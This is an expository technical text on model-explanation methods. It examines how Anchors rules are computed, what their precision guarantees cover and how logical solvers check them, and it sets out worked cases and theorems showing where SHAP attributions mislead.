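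Anchors for tabular data can be short. Ribeiro and colleagues explained boosted-tree models for three datasets. For loans from LendingClub, a FICO credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. In data on people released from prison, one anchor for a prediction of re-arrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

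#### Text

In the 2018 paper, Anchors alters text by replacing words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Most of the altered copies of "This movie is not bad" are therefore readable sentences.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out that Ribeiro's released code works differently by default. It gives each word outside the rule a 1/2 chance of being replaced by the placeholder "UNK", and it looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the most coverage. A rule with *k* words covers a share (1/2)^*k* of these copies, so the shortest rule also has the most coverage.

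Lopardo and colleagues define coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain all the words of the rule. This differs from the share of copies that keep those words. In their example, the anchor for a positive restaurant review is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. These four words occur together in 12% of the reviews, but only 6% of the copies would keep all four. Two rules of the same length can differ widely in how many real reviews they cover, and the default search doesn't take this into account.

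Replacing each occurrence of a word separately can also keep an important word out of the anchor. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever a review contains both "not" and "bad", and "bad" occurs five times in the review. The chance that all five disappear is 1/32, so a rule that contains only "not" has a precision of 97% and passes the threshold. The shortest anchor therefore leaves out "bad". LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

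Sentences full of placeholders are unrealistic inputs. Interventional SHAP also produces unrealistic inputs, but Anchors users can avoid placeholders. Ribeiro's code can fill the gaps using BERT, a language model, and Seldon's library can replace words with similar ones or use a language model to choose replacements.

Anchors can also explain any part of a more complex output that either occurs or doesn't, such as a particular word in a translation. In Portuguese, the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun. For "This is the question we must address", the anchor for translating "This" as "esta" was the words "This", "is" and "question", so the translation model was using the noun to choose the right form.

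When a model that answers questions about pictures was shown a photo of a dog, the anchor for its answer "dog" was the single word "What". This revealed a fault, because the model answered "dog" to nearly every question containing that word, even "What floor is featured in this picture?"

#### Images

For images, the features are patches of pixels, as in LIME. Anchors leaves the patches in the rule unchanged and covers the rest with another picture. Seldon's library can instead fill each remaining patch with that patch's average colour.

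Ribeiro and colleagues used Anchors to explain why Inception-V3, an image classifier, recognised a beagle. The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when these parts appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. People would find these pictures absurd, but the results show that the classifier can predict "beagle" without legs or a plausible background in the picture.

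### How well do the rules predict the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules with simulated users, programs that use the explanation of one prediction to predict the model's output for new cases. They trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, which covered census incomes (the "adult" dataset), re-arrests and LendingClub loans. They then explained predictions from a validation set and applied each explanation to a separate test set.

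An anchor is simple to use, because the user predicts the same class if the rule applies and otherwise makes no prediction. LIME doesn't define where its weights apply, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applied the weights to every test case. The other made a prediction only when LIME's linear model was confident enough, with the threshold set so that the average precision matched that of Anchors. The table gives all figures in per cent.

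| Dataset and model | Precision, Anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
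| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision columns make LIME look worse than it is. For boosted trees on the income data, the naive LIME user was right 81.0% of the time over all test cases, while the Anchors user was right 96.2% of the time but answered only 9.7% of them. The coverage columns are a fairer comparison because both users have the same precision there. LIME covered more cases in five of the nine tests, and Anchors covered more in the other four.

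Ribeiro and colleagues set the tuned LIME user's thresholds by looking at the test answers, which a real user wouldn't have, and the right value varied from 67% to 91% between models. The rules Anchors finds don't cover more cases, so its main advantage in this experiment is that the user knows when to answer without any tuning.

This result is weaker than the one from 2016, when Anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage. In that test, the LIME user applied an explanation to all cases within a certain distance. The 2018 paper reports that distance thresholds worked worse than confidence thresholds, so some of the earlier advantage probably came from a poor way of using LIME.

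### Choosing a set of rules

Most anchors apply to only a small share of cases, so people need several to understand a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues choose *K* anchors that together cover as many validation cases as possible. Their method, *submodular pick*, first takes the anchor that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining cases.

For Model B, it might start with "no cough", which covers half of the patients. Adding "no fever" raises the total to three quarters, because the only new patients are those with a cough but no fever. "Cough and fever" covers the rest. A rule never adds more coverage to a set of rules than it would add to a subset of them. This property, called *submodularity*, guarantees that the method reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for the same number of rules.

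For the boosted trees that predicted re-arrest, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases on average, while ten chosen anchors together covered about 50%. Anchors chosen this way also covered more cases than LIME explanations at the same precision, but neither method was clearly better when the explanations were chosen at random.

In the 2016 experiments, just two anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a dataset on hospital readmissions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that both models behaved simply over much of their input space, which favours short rules.

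To explain a whole model, Koriche and Bounia instead look for one small set of features that works for all inputs. They measure how often two random inputs that agree on those features get the same prediction. For Model B, the cough alone scores 0.75, because two patients without a cough always get the same prediction, while two patients with a cough do so only half the time. Averaging over all inputs makes the problem easier. If the features are independent, Koriche and Bounia can find a nearly optimal set efficiently as long as it is small, even when they can only query the model. But the set shows only which features matter, so a reader still needs rules such as "no fever" to know which values lead to which prediction.

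## What does an Anchors rule guarantee, and what does it cost to compute?

An Anchors rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the model's prediction stays the same for at least a share τ of the altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule. Anchors has to run the model on many copies to establish this, and these runs account for most of its computation. The guarantee covers only copies made in the same way, so it may not hold for the real inputs that a reader applies the rule to.

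### Borderline rules cost the most

With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, Anchors can accept a rule after 59 copies if all of them keep the prediction. Most rules have some exceptions, and checking them takes longer. If a share *p* of the copies keeps the prediction, the KL interval excludes 0.95 once the number of copies reaches

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,\ln\frac{p}{0.95}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.05}}.$$

The numerator is 3.0. If the observed share equals the rule's true precision, the formula gives these numbers:

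| True precision | Copies needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | Reject |
| 0.90 | 145 | Reject |
| 0.94 | 3,020 | Reject |
| 0.96 | 2,660 | Accept |
| 0.97 | 613 | Accept |
| 0.99 | 121 | Accept |
| 1.00 | 59 | Accept |

Near the 0.95 threshold, halving a rule's distance from it takes about four times as many copies, so a rule with a precision of 0.955 needs about 11,000. Seldon's looser test requires a lower bound of only 0.90, so it needs far fewer copies. With its default δ of 0.1, about 91 are enough for a rule with a precision of 0.96, but some rules with a true precision between 0.90 and 0.95 will also pass.

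Anchors also needs copies to choose which candidates to keep. To choose between "cough" and "fever", which are equally precise in Model B, it needs at least 600 copies for each at a tolerance ε of 0.1, and about 2,400 at 0.05.

For a model with 30 features, a beam search of width ten tests up to 870 candidate rules with one to four conditions. At an average of 100 copies per candidate, that is up to 87,000 model calls, which take about a minute and a half at one millisecond each or 24 hours at one second each. KernelSHAP needed 210,800 model calls for a model of the same size with 100 background rows, so Anchors doesn't necessarily take more computation.

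### Reusing earlier rules

*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces the number of calls by starting the search from a rule that Anchors found for a similar input. For each input it explains from scratch, MAnchors stores the unfinished rule from when its precision reached about 0.8. That rule has few conditions, so it is easier to adapt than a finished one.

When a new input is similar enough to a stored one, MAnchors replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, the word "best" explains a positive prediction for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen". MAnchors can replace it with "nice" for the new input "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". MAnchors drops conditions that contribute little, then adds new ones with the usual search until the rule's precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, it runs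 ordinary Anchors.

MAnchors achieved its largest speed-up with Llama 3 8B, a language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. It used 87% fewer samples and cut the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59, a speed-up of 8.74 times. Explaining all 2,100 reviews one after another would take a day and a half instead of twelve days. With another language model, Gemma-2-2B, the speed-up was 4.56 times on one set of texts and 2.91 times on another. With the other models it was between 1.69 and 2.11 times, but explanations for several of these were already fast. For example, ordinary Anchors took only 0.18 seconds to explain a boosted-tree prediction on census data.

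The rules became slightly worse. For Llama 3, precision hardly changed, but average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. For Gemma on the first set of texts, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu, Liu and Zhang attribute the loss to stored inputs that weren't similar enough to the new input, which add conditions that don't suit it.

Both methods ran with δ = 0.6 in these timings, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. At 0.6, ten copies that all keep the prediction are enough to accept a rule, compared with 59 at 0.05. The timings therefore apply to a much weaker guarantee, and the speed-up could differ with a strict one. MAnchors also needs up to 100 inputs per category to fill its memory, so it won't help someone who wants to explain a single prediction.

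Another way to avoid the sampling is to read rules directly from a decision tree. *ReasonX* does this by translating the tree into linear constraints. Unlike Anchors, it can also give examples of similar inputs that get a different prediction, and users can add constraints from their background knowledge. It can explain other kinds of models only through a tree that approximates them, so the reliability of its rules depends on how closely the tree matches the model.

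### Which errors does the guarantee allow?

A precision of 0.95 allows exceptions in 5% of the copies, and these exceptions may all be of one kind. Suppose 4% of the copies have a rare blood disorder, and the clinic's model rates everyone with that disorder as low-risk. The rule "cough and fever" then has a precision of 0.96 and passes, but it is wrong for every patient with the disorder.

The other probability, δ, is the allowed chance of error from unlucky sampling. If Anchors allows a 5% chance of error each time it checks a rule, and checks 40 rules all slightly below the threshold, up to two of them will pass on average. Dividing δ by the number of checks solves this problem with fairly little extra sampling. With 40 checks, the minimum number of copies rises from 59 to 131.

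### Real patients or invented ones?

In the correlated version of the cough-and-fever data, the rule "cough" for a patient with both symptoms has a precision of 0.8 under the formal definition, which uses only real patients with a cough. Its precision is 0.5 if Anchors instead takes random patients and gives them a cough.

The method Ribeiro and colleagues describe gives 0.5. So does Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, which draws random training rows, then overwrites only the columns named in the rule with values from rows that satisfy it.

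An R version of Anchors, in *R/perturbator.tabular.R*, gives a third answer. It starts from the patient's own row and replaces each feature outside the rule with probability *p*, using values from one random row. A fraction 1 − *p* of the copies therefore keep the patient's fever, and half of the rest get a fever from the random row. The precision of "cough" is 1 − *p*/2, which is 0.75 when *p* is 0.5. With a small enough *p*, almost any rule would meet the precision threshold, because the copies would hardly differ from the original.

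Independent filling can also overstate precision. For a patient with only a cough, whom the model rates as low-risk, independent filling gives the rule "cough" a precision of 50%. The model rates only 20% of real patients with a cough as low-risk.

As with SHAP, which number is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to one input while the others vary freely may prefer 0.5. But Anchors is meant to help people predict the model's output for new cases, and 0.8 is more useful for that because 80% of new patients with a cough will have a fever.

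Using only real rows that satisfy the rule would often leave too few. If a rule covers 5% of the data, finding 59 matches takes about 1,200 rows. One can still test a finished rule on real data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their simulated users. The average precision on unseen rows was between 93.4% and 99.7%, so independent filling did little harm on average in those three datasets. Individual rules can still do much worse than the average, so it is worth testing a particular rule before relying on it.

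### Narrow rules and conflicting rules

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the input changes the prediction, so an anchor needs many conditions to prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man in the census data whom the model placed in the higher income class with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age group, education, occupation, race and country. It applies to very few other people and reveals little except that he is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, because it gives some idea of which features push the prediction each way.

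Predictions of a rare class also have narrow anchors. Precision times coverage is the share of all copies that both satisfy the rule and get the prediction, and this can't exceed the share of copies that get the prediction at all. Under the formal definition, a rule with a precision of 0.95 therefore has a coverage of at most

$$\frac{\text{share of copies in the class}}{0.95}.$$

If 1% of patients are high-risk, no anchor for a high-risk patient can cover more than about 1.05% of all patients, however good the search is.

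Grouping numbers into bins can make a good rule impossible, as in the earlier example where the fever cutoff of 38°C fell in the middle of a bin. If temperatures are evenly spread within the bin, half of the copies fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, and no condition on another feature can raise the precision above 0.5. Moving the edge of the bin to 38°C solves the problem, but the analyst would have to know that the model changes its prediction there. Narrower bins make the problem less likely, but they increase the number of conditions to search.

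Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. If both have a precision of at least 0.95 on the same distribution, their overlap is at most 5% of the sum of their coverages. This is because at least one of them is wrong on every input they share, and each is wrong on at most 5% of the inputs it covers. If each rule covers 10% of patients, they conflict for at most 1% of all patients.

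This limit doesn't apply when Anchors fills in the other features independently, or when every text has its own perturbation distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues expect conflicts to be rare. If one occurs, they recommend alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the required precision.

### Which words end up in a text anchor?

Lopardo and colleagues analysed a version of Anchors for text that examines every possible rule instead of using beam search. For simple classifiers, this let them prove which words the best rule contains. They then tested the results with the released code.

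As the example with "not" and "bad" showed, a rule can omit a frequently repeated word even though the model's prediction depends on it. With the default threshold of 0.95, this starts at five occurrences, because the chance that at least one survives is 0.938 for four occurrences and 0.969 for five. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier that predicts "positive" whenever a review contains both "very" and "good". The anchor usually contained both words when "very" occurred four times, but usually omitted "very" when it occurred five times.

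The results are more reassuring for a linear classifier, where each word adds a fixed amount to the score every time it occurs. This amount is the word's coefficient times its *inverse document frequency*, which is larger for words found in fewer documents. An occurrence outside the rule stays in the text half the time, so including it in the rule raises the average score by half that amount. The best rule therefore contains the words with the largest positive amounts, and only as many as it needs for the precision to be high enough.

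In practice, this works much better for uncertain predictions than for confident ones. Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists.

| Reviews | All positive predictions | Probability below 0.75 |
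|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

When a model is very confident, many words can be removed without changing its prediction. Several rules of the same length then pass the threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random. If such an anchor includes "delicious" but not "friendly", the model doesn't necessarily give more weight to "delicious", because another run could return "friendly".

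Neural networks showed a similar pattern when Lopardo and colleagues ranked the words by the model's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. With a three-layer network, the overlap on Yelp reviews was 0.50 for all positive predictions and 0.82 for those with a probability below 0.75. Someone with access to the network can therefore use the gradient to find similar words much faster, but without a measured precision.

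The exhaustive version of Anchors, with exact precision values, never returns a rule containing a word that doesn't affect the model's prediction. The released code doesn't guarantee this, because it estimates precision from samples and doesn't check every rule.

### Checking the rules with logic

For some models, a computer can check whether a rule has any exceptions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted trees into logical constraints. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to look for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every possible input.

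The first example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, which the model classified as a reptile, the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two of the four conditions, no hair and no teeth, use features that none of the model's trees use. A rule without exceptions needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

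Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the anchors for every distinct row in five datasets. They changed each rule that had an exception until the solver could prove it, and removed any unneeded conditions from the others.

| Dataset | Anchors with at least one exception | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, proved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| LendingClub loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
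| Re-arrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

An anchor can fail this test and still meet the Anchors guarantee, because one exception among all possible inputs is enough to fail, while Anchors allows exceptions in 5% of the copies. On the re-arrest data, nearly every anchor had an exception somewhere, yet in Ribeiro and colleagues' test with a larger boosted-tree model, anchors were right for 94.8% of the unseen cases they covered. Counting the exceptions would be a fairer test than checking whether one exists. Still, the results show that readers shouldn't treat an anchor as a logical guarantee.

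Fewer of LIME's explanations than Anchors' had exceptions on four of the five datasets, but the comparison favoured LIME. LIME requires the number of features to be set in advance, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the number of conditions in a proved rule. On the German credit data, this gave LIME about four times as many features as Anchors used, and fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could be exceptions.

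#### Exceptions that could never occur

A solver considers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) excluded such cases by first searching the data for rules without exceptions, such as "if a person is a husband, he is married". They then required the solver to follow these rules when it looked for exceptions to an anchor.

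The share of anchors without any exception rose from 24% to 74% for decision lists (ordered sequences of if-then rules), from 14% to 73% for boosted trees, and from 7% to 70% for neural networks with binary weights. So most of the anchors that failed the stricter test failed only because of inputs that never occur in the data.

The true figures could be somewhat lower, because a pattern that holds throughout a small dataset may not hold in the wider population, and the solver would then ignore inputs that are unusual but possible. Even with such inputs excluded, more than a quarter of the anchors had an exception.

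#### The price of a proof

A proof needs access to the model and a way to translate it into constraints. To find a rule without unnecessary conditions, the solver starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For Model B's high-risk patient, it can't drop the fever or the cough, because patients with only one of these symptoms are low-risk. This takes one solver call per feature, but each call can take exponential time. Finding the shortest possible rule is even harder.

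For small models, computing a proved rule can be quicker than sampling. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues report that, for boosted trees, a proved rule took an average of 80 milliseconds over 62 datasets, compared with 351 for an anchor. For binary networks, the averages were 0.2 seconds for a proved rule and 11.4 seconds for an anchor. But the time varies a lot between datasets. In the 2019 experiments, which used 50 trees of depth 3 per class, repairing an anchor took an average of 0.12 seconds for COMPAS and 8.3 seconds for German credit. Finding the shortest rule for German credit took 63 seconds, compared with 0.39 seconds for the original anchor.

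Proved rules can also be too long to be useful, since nine conditions are more than most people can keep in mind. Excluding impossible inputs also helps shorten the rules. For decision lists on the re-arrest data, it cut the average length of the shortest rules from 9.5 conditions to 5.6.

These experiments used small tree ensembles, decision lists and networks with binary weights. Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion non-binary weights, is far beyond anything in these tests. A commercial model that accepts only queries can't be translated into constraints. Anchors can explain both kinds of model, but its precision is still an estimate from the copies it has tried.

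## Can a correctly computed explanation still mislead?

A correctly computed explanation can still mislead. An exact Shapley value combines a feature's effects in every coalition into one number, and very different models can produce the same number. An exact rule can also mislead readers who use it to answer a question it doesn't address. More computation won't solve either problem, because neither comes from sampling error.

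### Two models with the same attributions

Model A, from the earlier comparison with Model B, outputs 80 for a patient with both a cough and a fever and 0 for everyone else. Suppose Model C outputs 80 for anyone with at least one of these symptoms and −160 for anyone with neither. The four kinds of patient are again equally common. The table shows the SHAP calculation for a patient with both symptoms.

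| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both symptoms | 80 | 80 |
| Output with only one | 0 | 80 |
| Output with neither | 0 | −160 |
| Base value (average output) | 20 | 20 |
| *v* with one symptom known | 40 | 80 |
| Attribution of each symptom | (20 + 40)/2 = 30 | (60 + 0)/2 = 30 |

SHAP gives the same explanation for Models A and C, with a base value of 20 plus 30 points for each symptom. But if the patient's cough changes to "no", Model A's score drops to 0 and Model C's stays at 80. In Model C, a symptom contributes 60 points if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, but SHAP reports only the average of 30.

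Many other models have these same attributions. For any number *t*, a model that outputs 80 with both symptoms, *t* with exactly one and −2*t* with neither has a base value of 20 and attributions of 30 and 30. Model A has *t* = 0 and Model C has *t* = 80. When *t* = 200, removing the cough raises the score from 80 to 200, even though the cough's attribution is +30.

Anchors distinguishes Model A from Model C. If a score of at least 50 means high-risk, the anchor for Model A is "cough and fever". For Model C, either symptom is enough, so the anchor is either "cough" or "fever", with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. But an anchor can still mislead, because its conditions are enough for the prediction but may not be necessary. Readers who see the anchor "cough" may think the prediction depends on the cough, when the patient would still be high-risk without it because of the fever.

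SHAP interaction values also distinguish the models. The extra effect of having both symptoms is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 points in Model A and 80 − 80 − 80 + 20 = −60 in Model C. With two yes/no features, the base value and the interaction table determine all four outputs. With more features, two models can have the same base value and table but still differ in their interactions among three or more features.

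LIME's weights depend on its kernel width. With the same setup as for Model B, a width of 0.5 gives each symptom a weight of 78.6 in Model A and 4.3 in Model C, close to the true drops of 80 and 0 from removing it. A width of 1 gives 58.5 and 64.5, so each symptom seems to matter slightly more in Model C, where removing it has no effect.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this ambiguity affects any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output; this is the property SHAP calls local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both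 properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes between a reference input and the actual one.

The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. Suppose a user has to decide from the attributions alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let *p* be the user's chance of recognising a rising model in the worst case, and *q* the same for a falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

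$$p+q\le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "rising" 70% of the time has *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, which also add up to 1. "No better than random guessing" is meant in this sense. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the background data lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

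To see how the proof works, suppose a model scores patients by temperature alone and gives a patient at 38°C a score of 50. Completeness forces temperature's attribution to be 50 minus the average score. Whether the score rises or falls between 37.5 and 38.5°C, we can adjust the scores at other temperatures to make the average 20, so the attribution is 30 either way. Linearity extends the argument to data with more features, because the method must still give temperature the same attribution if the model uses only temperature.

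This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP gets the direction wrong half the time for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance for simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. With suitable background data, the attribution at *x* = 1 had the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time. For example, *x*² − *x* is rising at *x* = 1. If half the background values are −0.8 and half are 0.8, the average output is 0.64 and the output at 1 is 0, so the attribution is −0.64.

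Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that a value close to zero isn't enough to support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

#### The test on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. They then used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

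SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Most of the tabular datasets had about ten features and SHAP used 500 coalitions, so sampling error probably had little effect on those results.

The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage, however, because it treated a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative interventional attribution whenever its value is below average. Gradients and LIME estimate the slope directly. SHAP did poorly partly because the test used its attributions as slopes, but Bilodeau and colleagues chose this interpretation because other researchers have used SHAP that way.

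#### Which questions can still be answered?

For linear models, the attributions do show how the output would change if a feature changed. Dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between its value and its average gives the coefficient, unless that difference is zero. For any smooth model, the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the input. For larger changes, the reliable method is to change the input and run the model again. With Models A and C, a single call with the cough set to "no" shows how the output changes, which the attributions did not show.

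Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries are enough. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit for each unit of input, and the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such a change with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing therefore works best for a specific question about one or two features.

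SHAP has both of the properties in the theorem, but they don't guarantee useful answers about changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which is a different claim.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one can be closely predicted from the others. A computer has checked the four-line core proof, which starts from the fact that different models can fit the same data equally well. For example, one model might use a person's height in centimetres and an equally accurate one might use the height in inches, so no single ranking of those two features describes both models.

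### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

Researchers had already criticised Shapley values with individual examples. Bilodeau and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues (2020) with simple models whose SHAP values can be calculated exactly but still disagree with human intuition. This can happen when a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, because each feature gets half of the output, whatever their values. For inputs of 1 and 100, both get 50, although one value may be ordinary and the other extreme.

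*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance based on sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

Their main example is a decision tree with four yes/no features, which we can think of as vaccination and three symptoms. The model raises an alert (output 1) if a patient is unvaccinated and has exactly one symptom, and otherwise outputs 0. All 16 combinations are equally common and three trigger the alert, so the average output is 3/16.

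An unvaccinated patient with no symptoms gets no alert. The absence of all three symptoms guarantees this, whether or not the patient is vaccinated. No smaller set of the patient's features guarantees it, because a single symptom would trigger the alert in an unvaccinated patient. The three symptoms are therefore relevant and vaccination status is irrelevant. The table shows how much *v* rises when the patient's vaccination status becomes known.

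| Symptoms known to be absent | *v*, vaccination unknown | *v*, vaccination known | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vaccination's Shapley value is the average of the four contributions, 11/64 or about 0.172. The attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, and the three symptoms share the rest equally, at about −0.120 each. Vaccination therefore has the largest attribution in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

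Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is fundamentally flawed, but they define relevance by whether a feature helps guarantee the prediction, while SHAP compares this patient with the average patient. Unvaccinated patients trigger the alert twice as often as the average patient, so learning that this patient is unvaccinated raises the expected output, and the absence of symptoms then brings it down to zero. Vaccination is also irrelevant only in a narrow sense, because if the patient developed one symptom, it would decide whether the model raised an alert. SHAP's numbers are correct for the comparison it makes, but someone who uses them to find out what guarantees the prediction will get the wrong answer.

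To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and they counted a function if it had at least one problematic input. The last column of this table shows their case counts divided by the total number of inputs.

| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
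| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The share of inputs is more useful to someone explaining a single prediction. Even that share may not hold for real models, because most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would learn from data.

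*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses the objections that the examples are artificial and that Shapley values have more than one definition in this field. Switching between the three rules for correlated features wouldn't change the values in the vaccination example, because its features are independent. On the first objection, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that the same problems occur in arbitrarily many yes/no classifiers and in regression models. They also occur in models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so sudden jumps aren't the cause. These results show that the problems can occur in many kinds of model, but not how often they occur in trained ones.

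### Is the value function at fault?

The same group later narrowed its criticism. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that Shapley's way of dividing credit is sound and that the fault lies in the value function, which averages the model's outputs. They propose several replacements. One of these is the basis of the "corrected SHAP scores" in a later overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*:

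$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the unvaccinated patient, *v* is 1 only when all three symptoms are known, so each symptom gets 1/3 and vaccination gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The 2026 overview includes an even smaller example of the original problem. Here it is scaled up by 100 and applied to cough and fever. The model outputs 100 for anyone with a cough. Without a cough, it outputs 150 for patients with a fever and −50 for those without. For a patient with both symptoms, *v* is 75 with nothing known, 100 with only the cough known, 125 with only the fever known and 100 with both known. SHAP therefore gives the cough (25 − 25)/2 = 0 points and the fever (50 + 0)/2 = 25, even though the cough alone guarantees the output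 of 100. The corrected scores are 1 for the cough and 0 for the fever.

The correction doesn't solve the problem with Models A and C. For the patient with both symptoms, Model A needs both to guarantee a high-risk prediction, so whichever symptom becomes known second gets the full point. In Model C, either is enough, so the full point goes to whichever becomes known first. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 1/2 in both models. The corrected scores also discard information that SHAP provides. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and they can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

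The exact scores are also hard to compute, and no polynomial-time algorithm for them is known. The group's program, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling feature orders. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, and treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled row that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction. With many features, few rows match, so a set may look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

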